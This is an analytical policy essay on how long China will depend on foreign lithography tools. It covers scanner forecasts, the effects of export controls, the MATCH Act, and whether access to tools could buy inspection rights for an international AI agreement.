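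SMEE's 90 percent is hard to interpret. If the remaining 10 percent includes the lens or the laser, SMEE still can't build the machine without a foreign supplier. The term "front-end" covers any scanner used to make the chip itself, including types much simpler than immersion. SMEE has had sustained sales of only one of the oldest types. It built a prototype of a more advanced dry scanner in 2011 that never reached commercial sales, and in 2023 a shareholder announced a scanner for 28-nanometre chips and then withdrew the claim. Observers hoped that a government contract SMEE won in December 2025 was for that machine, but it was for a 110-nanometre tool. The report on the 2026 deliveries deserves more weight than SMEE's announcement because it names customers and quantities, so outsiders can check whether the machines arrive.

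### When domestic scanners could replace ASML's

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated when Chinese immersion scanners capable of 7-nanometre production will enter large-scale commercial use. It took ASML's history as a yardstick in two ways. One adds the time the global industry needed to the start of China's own effort. The industry took 30 years from its first DUV research tool in 1988 to TSMC's commercial 7-nanometre production in 2018, and 27 years from ASML's first DUV product in 1991. SMEE started in 2002 and sold its first comparable product in 2011, which gives

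2002 + 30 = 2032 and 2011 + 27 = 2038.

The other method compares machines. The forecasters judged that Yuliangsheng's prototype of 2025 was about as advanced as ASML's scanners of 2007. ASML shipped a 7-nanometre-capable model eight years after that, in 2015, and TSMC used such scanners commercially eleven years after, in 2018:

2025 + 8 = 2033 and 2025 + 11 = 2036.

Both ranges centre on about 2035. For EUV machines that can make 5-nanometre chips, the same two methods give 2038 to 2044 and 2037 to 2039.

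These estimates are starting points based on a single company, and they change with the year chosen for comparison. UBS, the Swiss bank, thinks Chinese capabilities resemble ASML's of around 2004. Using 2004 instead of 2007 in the second method would add three years. Yet UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion scanners within two to five years (2028 to 2031), partly because Chinese patents on light sources and lasers have surged. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a toolmaker can build many scanners for 28-nanometre chips before any fab relies on them for 7-nanometre ones. The forecasts nearly agree on EUV, since UBS thinks Chinese machines are unlikely within a decade.

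The same distinction applies to the first deliveries, which ChinaTechNews presented as an embarrassment for a forecast barely a month old. The AI Futures Project had already allowed for mass production of Yuliangsheng's scanner in 2027 and expected it to resemble a model ASML launched in 2009. ASML and TSMC needed another six and nine years after that launch, which again leads to 2033 and 2036. The deliveries would contradict the forecast only if the machines turned out to be much better than the 2009 model.

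Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. The AI Futures Project objects that "pre-commercial" would describe ASML's EUV machines at any time from 2006 to 2019. But it lists good reasons why China could develop EUV faster than ASML did. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked, so they can skip ASML's failed experiments. They can take imported scanners apart and hire people who have built them. A state fund of about $48 billion has lithography among its targets, and AI may speed up the software and simulation work.

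Other factors suggest a later date. ASML could rely on suppliers that were already world leaders, such as Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers, while many of China's component makers grew out of university projects. ASML also had TSMC, Samsung and Intel to test its machines. Chinese fabs have less experience and have been reluctant to give up production time to an inferior domestic scanner.

@lithos_graphein takes this last point further and rejects the 2030 estimates outright. The engineer argues that Nikon still can't get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs even though they are as good as ASML's, so a Chinese newcomer has little chance as long as Chinese fabs can buy some scanners from ASML. The engineer also argues that China is wrong to treat lithography like the other tools it has copied, and that its failures go back nearly two decades.

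The Nikon comparison is good evidence about a market where fabs choose freely. It is weaker evidence about China, because the government can press fabs to accept a worse machine and fabs can't buy ASML's best models. The engineer also accepts that the prediction would no longer hold if a servicing ban gave a Chinese toolmaker access to ASML's machine data.

Production targets give a separate, rough check. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese fabs could want more than 100 scanners a year. If Chinese output reached 20 in 2027 and doubled every year, it would pass 100 in 2030. If it grew by 30 percent a year, the growth rate ASML plans for its own output in 2027, it would pass 100 only in 2034. Both dates assume that fabs qualify the machines for the most demanding layers, which nobody has yet shown.

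Supplier-based verification will also probably weaken before China's commercial chipmakers stop needing foreign tools. A secret fab doesn't need to make a profit, so it could use scanners that are too slow or unreliable for a commercial one. It could also combine a few domestic scanners with ASML machines already in China, which it wouldn't have to order. Chinese academics and executives from companies including Naura and YMTC have proposed trial operation of a fully domestic 7-nanometre line as part of a target for the five-year plan that runs to 2030. If China met that target, at least one small line could run without foreign toolmakers five years before the AI Futures Project's central estimate of 2035. So 2035 is a reasonable planning date for large-scale independence, but a verification system that relies on vendors noticing every new fab could start missing some from about 2030.

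### What would change the estimate

Repeat orders would be the best evidence for an earlier date. A fab may accept its first domestic scanner under political pressure, but if SMIC tests one for several months and then orders ten more for its production lines, the machine probably works. The AI Futures Project likewise gives much more weight to SMIC adopting many Yuliangsheng scanners than to any announcement from SMEE. If Aishengna delivers far fewer than 20 machines in 2027, or delivers 20 but fabs use them only for undemanding layers, the estimate should move later.

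The next CSET update could matter as much as news about scanners. If Chinese companies still had about 1 percent of the market for atomic layer deposition in 2028, an advanced fab would need foreign suppliers even with a perfect domestic scanner. Analysts should also watch whether Aishengna replaces its Japanese parts and whether fabs qualify Chinese resist. The Chinese company Nata already sells resist for advanced DUV scanners, but those sales brought in only a little over 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in 2024.

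China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 14 percent in the second, but this is a less reliable sign that China needs fewer foreign tools. There are so few Chinese-made scanners that competition from them can hardly be the main cause. Export limits or earlier stockpiling could have caused the drop.

A first working chip from the EUV prototype would be a real advance, but ASML took ten years to get from its full prototype to commercial 5-nanometre production at TSMC. A production line with no foreign tools would change the estimate much more, even if it made older chips. Memory makers may build such a line before processor makers do. YMTC, which bought roughly half of its equipment from American suppliers before the restrictions of 2022, is now moving towards fabs with mostly domestic tools, according to the South China Morning Post. It would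 still have to order the remaining tools abroad.

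## Judging whether export controls prolong or shorten the dependence

Export controls could prolong or shorten China's dependence on foreign chipmaking tools. A Chinese fab that can't buy an ASML scanner may make fewer chips, or it may give a Chinese toolmaker the orders and test time it needs to catch up. Washington and its allies need to know which effect is stronger, because they can also use access to their tools to bargain for concessions such as inspections.

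### Threat and relief

A government can threaten to impose a control, and once it has done so, it can offer to lift it. Imposing the control ends its use as a threat, since China has no reason to make concessions to avoid a loss it has already suffered. The United States and its allies currently have both kinds of leverage. They can offer to sell China EUV scanners, which they have denied it since 2019, and they can threaten to stop selling it immersion scanners, which they still supply in large numbers.

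Both kinds of leverage lose value as Chinese substitutes appear. Suppose that doing without a foreign tool costs China a constant amount L per year until a domestic tool replaces it in year T. In year t, keeping or regaining access is then worth at most

V = L × (T − t).

If T is 2035, access is worth 8L in 2027 and 4L in 2031. Suppose a control imposed in 2027 speeds up Chinese toolmakers and brings T forward to 2033. An offer of relief in 2031 would then be worth only 2L. If the control instead delayed them until 2037, the same offer would be worth 6L.

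Stockpiles weaken a threat to stop sales. If Chinese fabs have stored enough scanners for s years of expansion, a ban won't hurt them until the scanners run out, and V falls to L × (T − t − s). The memory makers have reportedly stored three years' supply, which would reduce eight years of leverage over them to five. China would also give less weight to a threat if it doubted Washington would carry it out, and to an offer of relief that the next president could withdraw.

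The threat of export controls can also lead a company to replace foreign technology before any controls take effect. In 2019, YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people working on it full-time at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant American controls applied to the company at the time, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. YMTC was reacting to the possibility of future controls, without any benefit to the United States.

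Washington has traded relief from export controls before. In 2025 Trump suspended for one year a rule that extended American controls to affiliates of listed Chinese companies, and Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece in favor of preserving Trump's freedom to bargain. The rule was new, so Chinese companies had had little time to adapt to it.

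### The case that controls preserve leverage

Supporters of controls point first to how few advanced chips China makes. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute put Chinese output at 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the American-led chip industry, and attribute much of this gap to the denial of EUV scanners. SMIC can approach what EUV achieves by using immersion scanners and multi-patterning, but Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that its 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent.

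The same workaround uses up scanner time. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a Chinese fab needs one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, about 40 percent of the chips on such a wafer work, compared with the usual 80 percent. Together these figures imply three to four times as much scanner time for each usable chip. David Dai of Bernstein told the newspaper that Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

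Controls may also slow learning by Chinese fabs and toolmakers. Foreign toolmakers train their customers, and before October 2022 they could help Chinese fabs plan and run advanced production. Industry sources told CSIS that this sometimes included contract research on advanced processes. Foreign companies could also generally sell parts and expert advice to Chinese toolmakers. The 2022 rules cut off much of this help.

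In this view, China's recent progress comes from gaps in the controls. Washington tightened its rules in 2022, but the Netherlands didn't extend its own to a wider range of immersion scanners until September 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the delay gave Chinese chipmakers two years to stockpile. They would control scanners by technical capability, whatever chips the buyer says it will make, and apply a presumption of denial to the whole country, so that officials refuse licences by default. They would also stop ASML from servicing capable machines already in China, because with regular maintenance the existing fleet could run indefinitely.

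### The case that controls erode it

A Chinese fab with a free choice will usually prefer the foreign scanner, as Nikon's difficulties in competing with ASML suggest. A ban takes away that choice and gives Chinese toolmakers customers they couldn't have won, whose production lines let them find and correct faults in their tools. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that further restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). ASML has an interest in this argument because the restrictions would reduce its sales, but the mechanism is plausible.

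The second objection is that Chinese sales help foreign toolmakers pay for the research that keeps them ahead. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China. If it lost all these sales and kept spending the same share of revenue on research, its research budget would fall by about a fifth. A smaller foreign lead would reduce the annual cost L of doing without foreign tools, and therefore the value of any leverage.

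The lasting loss is probably less than a fifth. CSIS judges that earlier controls moved some demand for tools out of China without changing total demand much. If a fab in Germany or Taiwan makes the chips that a Chinese fab can't, it needs scanners too. But moving production takes time, and China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. A ban that covered the fabs making those chips would disrupt more trade than the earlier controls did.

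As of 2024, the toolmakers' losses had not appeared. Revenue at the three largest American companies grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is partly an estimate. Much of the later growth came from stockpiling. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less while they put the tools they already had into use. Sales figures from those years are therefore a poor guide to what a lasting ban would cost.

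### What the record shows about cause

China's effort to replace foreign tools began before the controls. A 2006 national plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology, and the state's chip investment fund invested in AMEC in 2015. That year a roadmap for the Made in China 2025 programme set targets for domestic tools, including immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030. The controls therefore did not cause the policy, though they may have changed how urgently companies pursued it.

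The roadmap also provides a rough test. If controls had greatly accelerated Chinese lithography, one might expect China to be ahead of the schedule it set before the controls began. It is behind, since the first deliveries of domestic immersion scanners were due only in 2026. However, the targets may always have been unrealistic, so controls could still have sped up the work modestly.

Growth in Chinese toolmakers' research spending shows no clear break between the periods before and after the controls. CSIS collected figures from the eight largest listed toolmakers and found that spending grew very fast from 2015 onwards, though growth slowed somewhat after 2021. CSIS considers two explanations consistent with the data. The controls of 2018 to 2020 may have made China want its own tools without cutting off foreign help, while those of 2022 and 2023 did cut it off. Alternatively, fabs may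 have temporarily spent their money on stockpiling foreign machines.

Its data mostly end in 2023, and the domestic share has risen a lot since then. Bernstein put the share at about 15 percent in 2023. Together with Bernstein's figures for 2021 and 2026, that implies a rise of roughly three percentage points a year both from 2021 to 2023 and from 2023 to 2026. Both periods had export controls, so the comparison is between looser and tighter ones.

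Stockpiling foreign equipment also distorts the domestic share. If Chinese toolmakers sell $10 billion of equipment at home and foreign companies sell $40 billion, the domestic share is 20 percent. If the fabs then stop stockpiling and foreign sales fall to $30 billion, the share rises to 25 percent, even though Chinese toolmakers have not sold more or improved their tools. This may explain part of the rise since 2024.

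One could instead compare types of tool. With C for the domestic share in controlled categories and U for the share in uncontrolled ones, the estimated effect of a control is

(C after − C before) − (U after − U before).

This comparison works only if both shares would have grown equally without the control, and if the control doesn't affect the second group. Neither condition holds. Governments chose to control lithography because it is hard to copy, so Chinese toolmakers' tiny share of the lithography market in CSET's data doesn't prove that controls held it back. And a fab that loses its American etchers may also replace its American polishing machines before Washington restricts them.

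Hwatsing's jump in polishing machines in 2023 came just after the controls of October 2022. That timing alone is not strong evidence that the controls sped up China's toolmaking, because one company with a good new product could have made the same jump without them.

Other industries show that open trade does not always keep China dependent. The United States put no controls on equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates that industry. Tesla's Shanghai factory gets more than 95 percent of its parts from local suppliers, which now also serve its Chinese rivals. But solar equipment and electric cars are simpler than advanced chipmaking tools, and CSIS concludes that a technology's complexity predicts China's progress better than controls do.

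CSIS's figures also omit SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which are among the companies most likely to have responded to controls. The subsidiaries may build machines for Huawei's own network of fabs. If controls prompted most of Huawei's work on tools, the figures understate how much controls accelerated Chinese toolmaking.

The evidence best fits a mixed effect. Controls have probably helped Chinese companies sell the tools they could already make, but made the most difficult tools harder to develop. The dependence lasts until China can make every indispensable tool, so controls could prolong it even while raising the domestic share. This might not hold for lithography, because a ban on foreign scanners gives Chinese scanner makers the customers they most lack.

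A ban on finished scanners alone is more likely to shorten the dependence than a ban that also covers imported parts. Banning scanners gives Shanghai Aishengna a market, but the company will find it harder to serve that market if the parts it imports are banned too.

### What the MATCH Act would ban

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, introduced in the House and Senate in April 2026, would restrict both, as well as servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service advanced Chinese fabs, while their American competitors cannot. The bill would press allies to adopt equivalent rules.

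The bill has two main parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The first would ban exports of immersion scanners to anywhere in China. The original bill also banned cryogenic etchers, which work at very low temperatures, but an amendment removed them. The second would apply a presumption of denial to new tools, spare parts and technical support for all fabs and affiliates of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. It would cover new subsidiaries automatically, which addresses one way machines have reached restricted companies.

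If allies didn't act in time, Washington would extend its own rules to their machines. Its main tool is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets the United States regulate foreign goods that depend on American technology. ASML's scanners use light sources from Cymer in California, so Washington has a basis for claiming jurisdiction over them. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026), which the bill's House sponsor offered for the defence bill in June, would also have officials consider controls on components such as optics, lasers and deep-ultraviolet light sources.

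The two chambers worked from different terms.

| Provision | Senate version | House amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Longest possible wait | 240 days | 300 days |
| Servicing at designated fabs | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |

Both versions would give Chinese fabs time to buy more machines. At the 2024 rate of about 90 scanners a year, they could add 59 in 240 days and 74 in 300, if the Dutch government let ASML ship them. That would enlarge the known fleet of 343 by roughly a fifth and weaken the threat before it took effect. To limit this risk, Baumgartner's text would allow an extension only if officials report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

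### Support, opposition and passage

The bill has sponsors in both parties, including the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed it as a way to close the gap between American and allied controls. Amuse on X cites figures from the House committee's investigation showing that sales by five leading foreign suppliers to Chinese state-owned companies rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. The sponsors believe such sales show that controls mostly redirect trade when they bind some suppliers more than others.

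The Dutch government has formally rejected the bill, citing its sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, IO+ reports. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands was focused on stopping the bill from passing. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit, and the European Union has also objected, according to Amuse on X. The newsletter adds that the Dutch trade minister would ask the administration not to enforce the law if Congress passed it. Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

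Three American business groups, including SEMI, urged Senate leaders in October to reconsider. They warned that technical definitions written into law go out of date and that rigid restrictions would encourage Chinese substitutes. For example, a definition that names immersion scanners would still block them after China could build its own. Baumgartner's text partly addresses this objection by having officials review the list every year and assess whether China makes a comparable tool in high volume.

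Congress had not passed the act by early December 2026, but it was close. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval leaders needed to include it in the final defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Congress had not yet published the final text, so it was unclear which deadline for allies had survived. If Trump signed the bill around 20 December, that deadline would fall between mid-May and mid-October 2027, depending on the version and any extension.

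Eastland's sources described one significant change. Earlier provisions would have banned companies such as ASML from maintaining restricted scanners, but the agreed version lets them do so with American permission. The difference could be small. Baumgartner's June text also required only a licence for servicing, but it told officials to certify each year that they judged servicing applications by the same standard as export applications, which is a presumption of denial.

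### Would ending service help Chinese toolmakers?

The strictness of these licences matters because Shanghai Aishengna could, according to @lithos_graphein, take over ASML's local staff and machine data. The engineer told the Hindustan Times that the company could also take scanners apart.

Chinese fabs own their scanners and could take one apart today, but they would lose a productive machine and perhaps ASML's help with the others. If ASML stopped maintaining the scanners, they would gradually produce less, so a fab would lose less by taking one apart. Former ASML engineers would know how to calibrate the machines and which faults recur. That knowledge could help Aishengna with reliability, where its own scanners are weak, but it would help much less with making lenses and lasers, which ASML itself gets from specialised suppliers. The claim is therefore more convincing about maintaining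 ASML's machines than about building their equivalent.

If the vendors stopped servicing their machines in China, output would fall, with yields perhaps starting to drop within 12 to 18 months. Aishengna's engineers would eventually learn to service the machines themselves, but that would take time. An offer to resume service would probably be worth most while they were still learning, and less as they succeeded. The vendors would also no longer be able to monitor the machines, so a ban would make verification harder even if it slowed production.

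### Leverage under a fixed law

If the act passes, it will also affect who can offer China relief. ChinaTalk points out that no future president could undo the controls alone. This makes the threat more credible, because allies and Beijing would know that the administration had to act. But Amuse on X argues that mandatory controls weaken every offer that depends on the president's discretion. Its example is a bargain with the Dutch in which Trump might accept an immediate end to servicing at a few advanced fabs in exchange for leaving older ones alone.

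The argument applies even more directly to China. Under Baumgartner's text, an extension depends on progress by allies, and American controls on allied tools end once an ally adopts equivalent ones. Neither provision lets the president lift the controls in return for a Chinese concession, such as access for inspectors. Officials could still approve individual licences, since a presumption of denial allows exceptions, but a general exemption would probably need a vote in Congress. Beijing might value an exemption passed by Congress more than a president's promise, because the next president couldn't reverse it as easily.

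The June text would expire after five years. If the final law kept that clause and Trump signed it in December 2026, the controls would lapse at the end of 2031 unless Congress renewed them. That is well before 2035, the central estimate for when Chinese scanners will be good enough to make 7-nanometre chips on a large scale. An offer of early relief would lose value as the expiry date approached, since Beijing could wait for the law to expire.

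## Deciding whether verification must be agreed before the dependence ends

Washington may have to ask for inspections in China while Chinese fabs still need ASML's scanners. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Allied toolmakers sell machines that China can't yet make, which gives the United States and its allies leverage.
2. This leverage is shrinking as Chinese toolmakers improve.
3. Without it, China would be less willing to grant inspection rights.
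4. Inspection rights tend to last once a state has granted them.
5. Washington should therefore seek them now, even if the first agreement is weak.

All four premises have to hold. If inspection rights disappear along with the leverage, for example, an early agreement secures only a few years of inspections, and China keeps the tools it received in return.

### Who has argued this

The closest published version of this argument is about AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined twenty ways to govern AI through hardware, including meters inside chips that would count their calculations. Nearly all of the most advanced chips come from TSMC, Samsung and Intel, so the few governments with influence over these companies could require such meters. Ansari warns that this power will fade as chipmaking spreads. By the estimates Ansari cites, leading chip firms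 would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and another four years would pass before enough chips carried them. If work began in 2026, that point would come between late 2031 and 2034. The later date is just before 2035, the central estimate for Chinese scanners.

Others expect the opportunity to shrink for different reasons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that supply-chain bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer governments wait. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, starts from the small number of leading AI laboratories, about two dozen across both countries. Its author expects rules to become harder to enforce as the laboratories' commercial networks grow.

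None of these works proposes trading foreign tools for inspections at Chinese toolmakers, so the five steps are a reconstruction that extends Ansari's reasoning from chip meters to inspection rights. Inspections could begin sooner than metering because they don't have to wait for new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that physical inspections of data centres could start immediately if governments allowed access. But inspectors can't enter a Chinese fab without Beijing's consent, whereas a government could order TSMC to install meters without asking the chips' buyers.

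### Whether tools can buy inspection rights

Beijing wants relief from export controls. Chinese AI developers consistently say that a shortage of chips is their main constraint, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). McGuire recalls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks to discuss risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. This evidence concerns chips, but a country that can't buy enough chips has good reason to want the machines that make them.

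A state that wants relief from economic pressure may still be unwilling to accept inspections in exchange. The China Focus essay takes three conditions for successful economic pressure from the political scientist William Norris. The state applying the pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must have no other supplier, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept.

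Scanners meet the condition about suppliers better than most goods do. It is less clear which side needs the other more, because China controls about 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earths. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interpreted Washington's decision to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China partly as an admission that Chinese counter-pressure worked.

The condition on the size of the demand is the hardest to meet. Inspectors with a right to visit any relevant site would see much of an industry that Beijing regards as vital to its security. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control. McGuire adds that leading Chinese military strategists blame arms control concessions for weakening the Soviet Union.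 A demand made under pressure could easily confirm that view. Access to tools might therefore be enough to secure inspections at a few declared fabs, but it would be little to offer in return for access to the whole country.

China might also refuse the goods. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe reports that Beijing approves some imports of foreign AI chips only if the buyer also purchases a minimum of domestic ones. In December 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was unsure whether China would accept his company's advanced chips even if Washington allowed the sales, according to Semafor's *China cools on Nvidia chips* (2025). China may be less likely to refuse scanners, since its fabs have bought them in large numbers while they could. But Tang and Tran warn that each new layer of monitoring gives China another reason to replace American technology.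 If the same is true of chipmaking tools, selling scanners on condition of inspections could shorten the dependence that makes the offer attractive to China.

China would plausibly grant less without this leverage, but other kinds of leverage exist. The United States and the Soviet Union never supplied each other's nuclear weapons programmes, yet each eventually accepted the other's inspectors at its missile sites. Each could offer limits on its own missiles in return. Washington could similarly offer limits on American AI, and China may come to value those limits more than scanners.

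### How quickly the leverage could disappear

If China reaches large-scale independence around 2035, negotiators would have eight years from 2027, but they may not be able to use all of them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* suggests that China will hide important breakthroughs until they are ready for use, so Washington may learn of them one or two years late. American officials who planned to negotiate in the last two years of the dependence might find it had already ended.

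Leverage can also fall before a Chinese tool works well. In September 2025 SMIC had only begun testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner, but RANE's *China's Chip Advances Increase Beijing's Leverage in Talks With the U.S* (2025) already counted the test among the advances that strengthened China's position. A government that expects to have its own scanners in three years will concede less today to get foreign ones, even if the expectation proves too optimistic.

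Rising demand for chips could slow the decline in the value of access to foreign tools, though not in the final years, when little dependence is left. CSIS expects China's workarounds to reach their limit if training a leading AI model requires millions of chips by 2030. China would then lose more from each year without foreign tools than it does now. If that yearly loss doubled while the remaining dependence fell from eight years to four, access would be worth as much as before.

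With a delay, an agreement could also need more governments to cooperate. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make verification easier by concentrating AI chips in fewer countries. If Chinese toolmakers could one day sell complete production lines abroad, a bilateral agreement would not cover the fabs that bought them.

### Whether inspection rights last

The best historical support for starting early is Baker's finding that all of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. Inspections under the nonproliferation regime, which seeks to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, began with research reactors and grew to cover all nuclear facilities in a state. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before inspecting long-range ones, where the stakes were higher.

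Early nuclear verification systems had serious gaps, and inspectors who concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The strongest widely used later systems have had no known major failure, although they have faced only a few known attempts at serious violations. Baker concludes that governments should build an initial, incomplete system for AI, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly once they have the will. A limited system would set precedents and let both sides learn whether inspections harm them as much as they fear.

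This history shows how strong systems began, but not how often weak ones became strong. It is also little evidence of whether a state will keep admitting inspectors when its interests change. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002. In 2021, after the United States had left the nuclear deal and restored sanctions, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023.

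So the claim that rights tend to last is the weakest of the four premises. Iran's case is the most relevant to trading tools for inspections, because Iran had accepted the wider access as part of a bargain for economic relief, and the access ended not long after the relief did.

### The commitment problem

An agreement that suits both sides today can fail because one of them expects to be stronger later. International relations theorists call this a commitment problem. The political scientist James Fearon used it to explain why states sometimes fight even though a settlement would leave both better off. No higher authority can stop a rising state from demanding better terms once it is stronger. A declining state that foresees this may prefer to fight while it has the advantage.

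China's position in toolmaking is improving relative to America's. In 2027 it could sincerely promise permanent inspections in exchange for scanners. By 2035 it may no longer need the scanners, and it would then lose little by sending the inspectors home. American officials can foresee this in 2027, so they may reject the bargain, even though both countries would gain if China could bind itself to it.

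China has similar reasons to doubt the United States. A new president could restore the controls after inspectors had mapped China's toolmaking industry, and Washington would then know which suppliers to target. If the American lead in AI grew, the United States might also see less reason to keep accepting limits on its own models.

Better monitoring doesn't solve this because, as Friedman points out, it can show that a state has broken an obligation but can't give the state a reason to keep complying as relative power changes. Friedman is criticizing Plan A, the US-China agreement that AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, under which the two governments would delay superintelligence until 2040. Friedman reports that the group sees a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

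Washington can limit its risk by releasing tools gradually and stopping deliveries if inspections stop, but this works only while China still wants the next delivery.

### A model of when China would leave

A simple model shows how long a bargain of tools for inspections might last. Its numbers are invented and serve only as illustration. Suppose that relief from export controls is worth b₀ a year to China at first, and that this value shrinks at a rate λ as Chinese tools replace foreign ones. Inspections cost China c a year in lost secrecy, disruption and sovereignty. They also bring it m a year in mutual security, because China can check what the United States is doing. In year t, China's gain from staying in the agreement is

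b₀·e^(−λt) + m − c.

If m is at least as large as c, China stays even after the relief has become worthless. If m is smaller, China leaves when the relief no longer covers the difference, which happens at

t* = ln(b₀ / (c − m)) / λ.

With b₀ = 10, c − m = 2 and λ = 0.2 a year, that gives ln(5) / 0.2, or about 8 years. The table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Years until China leaves |
|---|---|
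| Starting values | 8.0 |
| Relief is worth twice as much (b₀ = 20) | 11.5 |
| The net cost of inspections is half as high (c − m = 1) | 11.5 |
| Relief loses value half as fast (λ = 0.1) | 16.1 |
| Relief loses value one and a half times as fast (λ = 0.3) | 5.4 |
| Mutual security covers the cost of inspections (m ≥ c) | Never |

Each doubling of the relief adds only three and a half years. Halving the net cost of inspections has the same effect, but that cost can fall to zero, in which case China has no reason to leave. The case with λ = 0.3 corresponds to Tang and Tran's warning that monitoring may speed up the search for substitutes.

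In this model, if the relief loses value at the same rate with or without an agreement, China leaves in year 8 regardless of when the agreement began. Delaying the signing from the start to year 4 therefore cuts the years of inspections from eight to four. China's total gain over the life of the agreement shrinks much faster, from about 24 to about 4. Signing would also have one-off drawbacks for China, such as revealing sites it had kept secret, and if these came to more than 4, it would refuse to sign in year 4. China can therefore become unwilling to start an agreement well before the dependence ends.

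Time can also help the agreement if m grows. Suppose m rises by 0.15 a year because AI becomes more dangerous and China learns more from its own inspections in the United States. The shortfall of 2 then takes about 13 years to disappear. China would have no reason to join before then without relief, but with relief it gains from the agreement every year. Once the relief is worth little, only mutual security can keep China in, and by then it is enough to do so. For m to be large, China must be able to inspect American fabs and toolmakers too, since it would learn nothing about the United States from a one-sided system.

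China might leave earlier than the formula predicts, because delivered scanners keep working after the inspectors have gone. It could use the agreement to stockpile scanners and then withdraw. The prospect of sanctions or damage to its reputation would give it a reason to stay longer.

A shared interest may not last either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a mutual pause in AI development that rests entirely on the gains to both countries, with no trade in tools. Each country needs enough time to respond if the other secretly resumes work. That time shrinks during the pause because the supply of computing power keeps growing, so a cheater could catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. Deterring a violation then takes more monitoring, until the cost of monitoring exceeds what one of the countries gains from the pause.

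In Gan's illustrative example, the two countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the pause can last 25.5 months.

In Gan's model, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Independence from foreign tools could eventually move China towards equal computing power, weakening American leverage and increasing the monitoring needed to verify a pause.

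### Waiting for more pressure or a clearer danger

McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, agrees that leverage matters but would build more of it before seeking an agreement. He believes China will reject serious limits as long as it thinks it can catch up, and that no agreement would be verifiable under current conditions. He would tighten export controls until the American lead in AI grew from eight months to 18 or 24 months. China might then accept inspections to restrain American models it had come to fear.

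McGuire wants any dialogue to exclude export controls, so under this strategy Washington couldn't offer scanners in exchange for inspections. The leverage would come from the American lead in AI, but that lead rests largely on China's shortage of chips, which Chinese toolmakers are trying to end. McGuire's approach therefore has a time limit too, though he gives no date for it. It would be the better choice if tighter controls widened the lead quickly and China's toolmakers made slow progress. If the controls instead gave those toolmakers the customers they lacked, Washington would have used up its leverage without getting any inspections.

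The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues against slowing AI at all, because China would benefit if others slowed down while it caught up. This is a serious objection to a long pause in American development, but a weaker one to an early agreement that only registers tools and opens some fabs to inspection, since American companies could keep training models.

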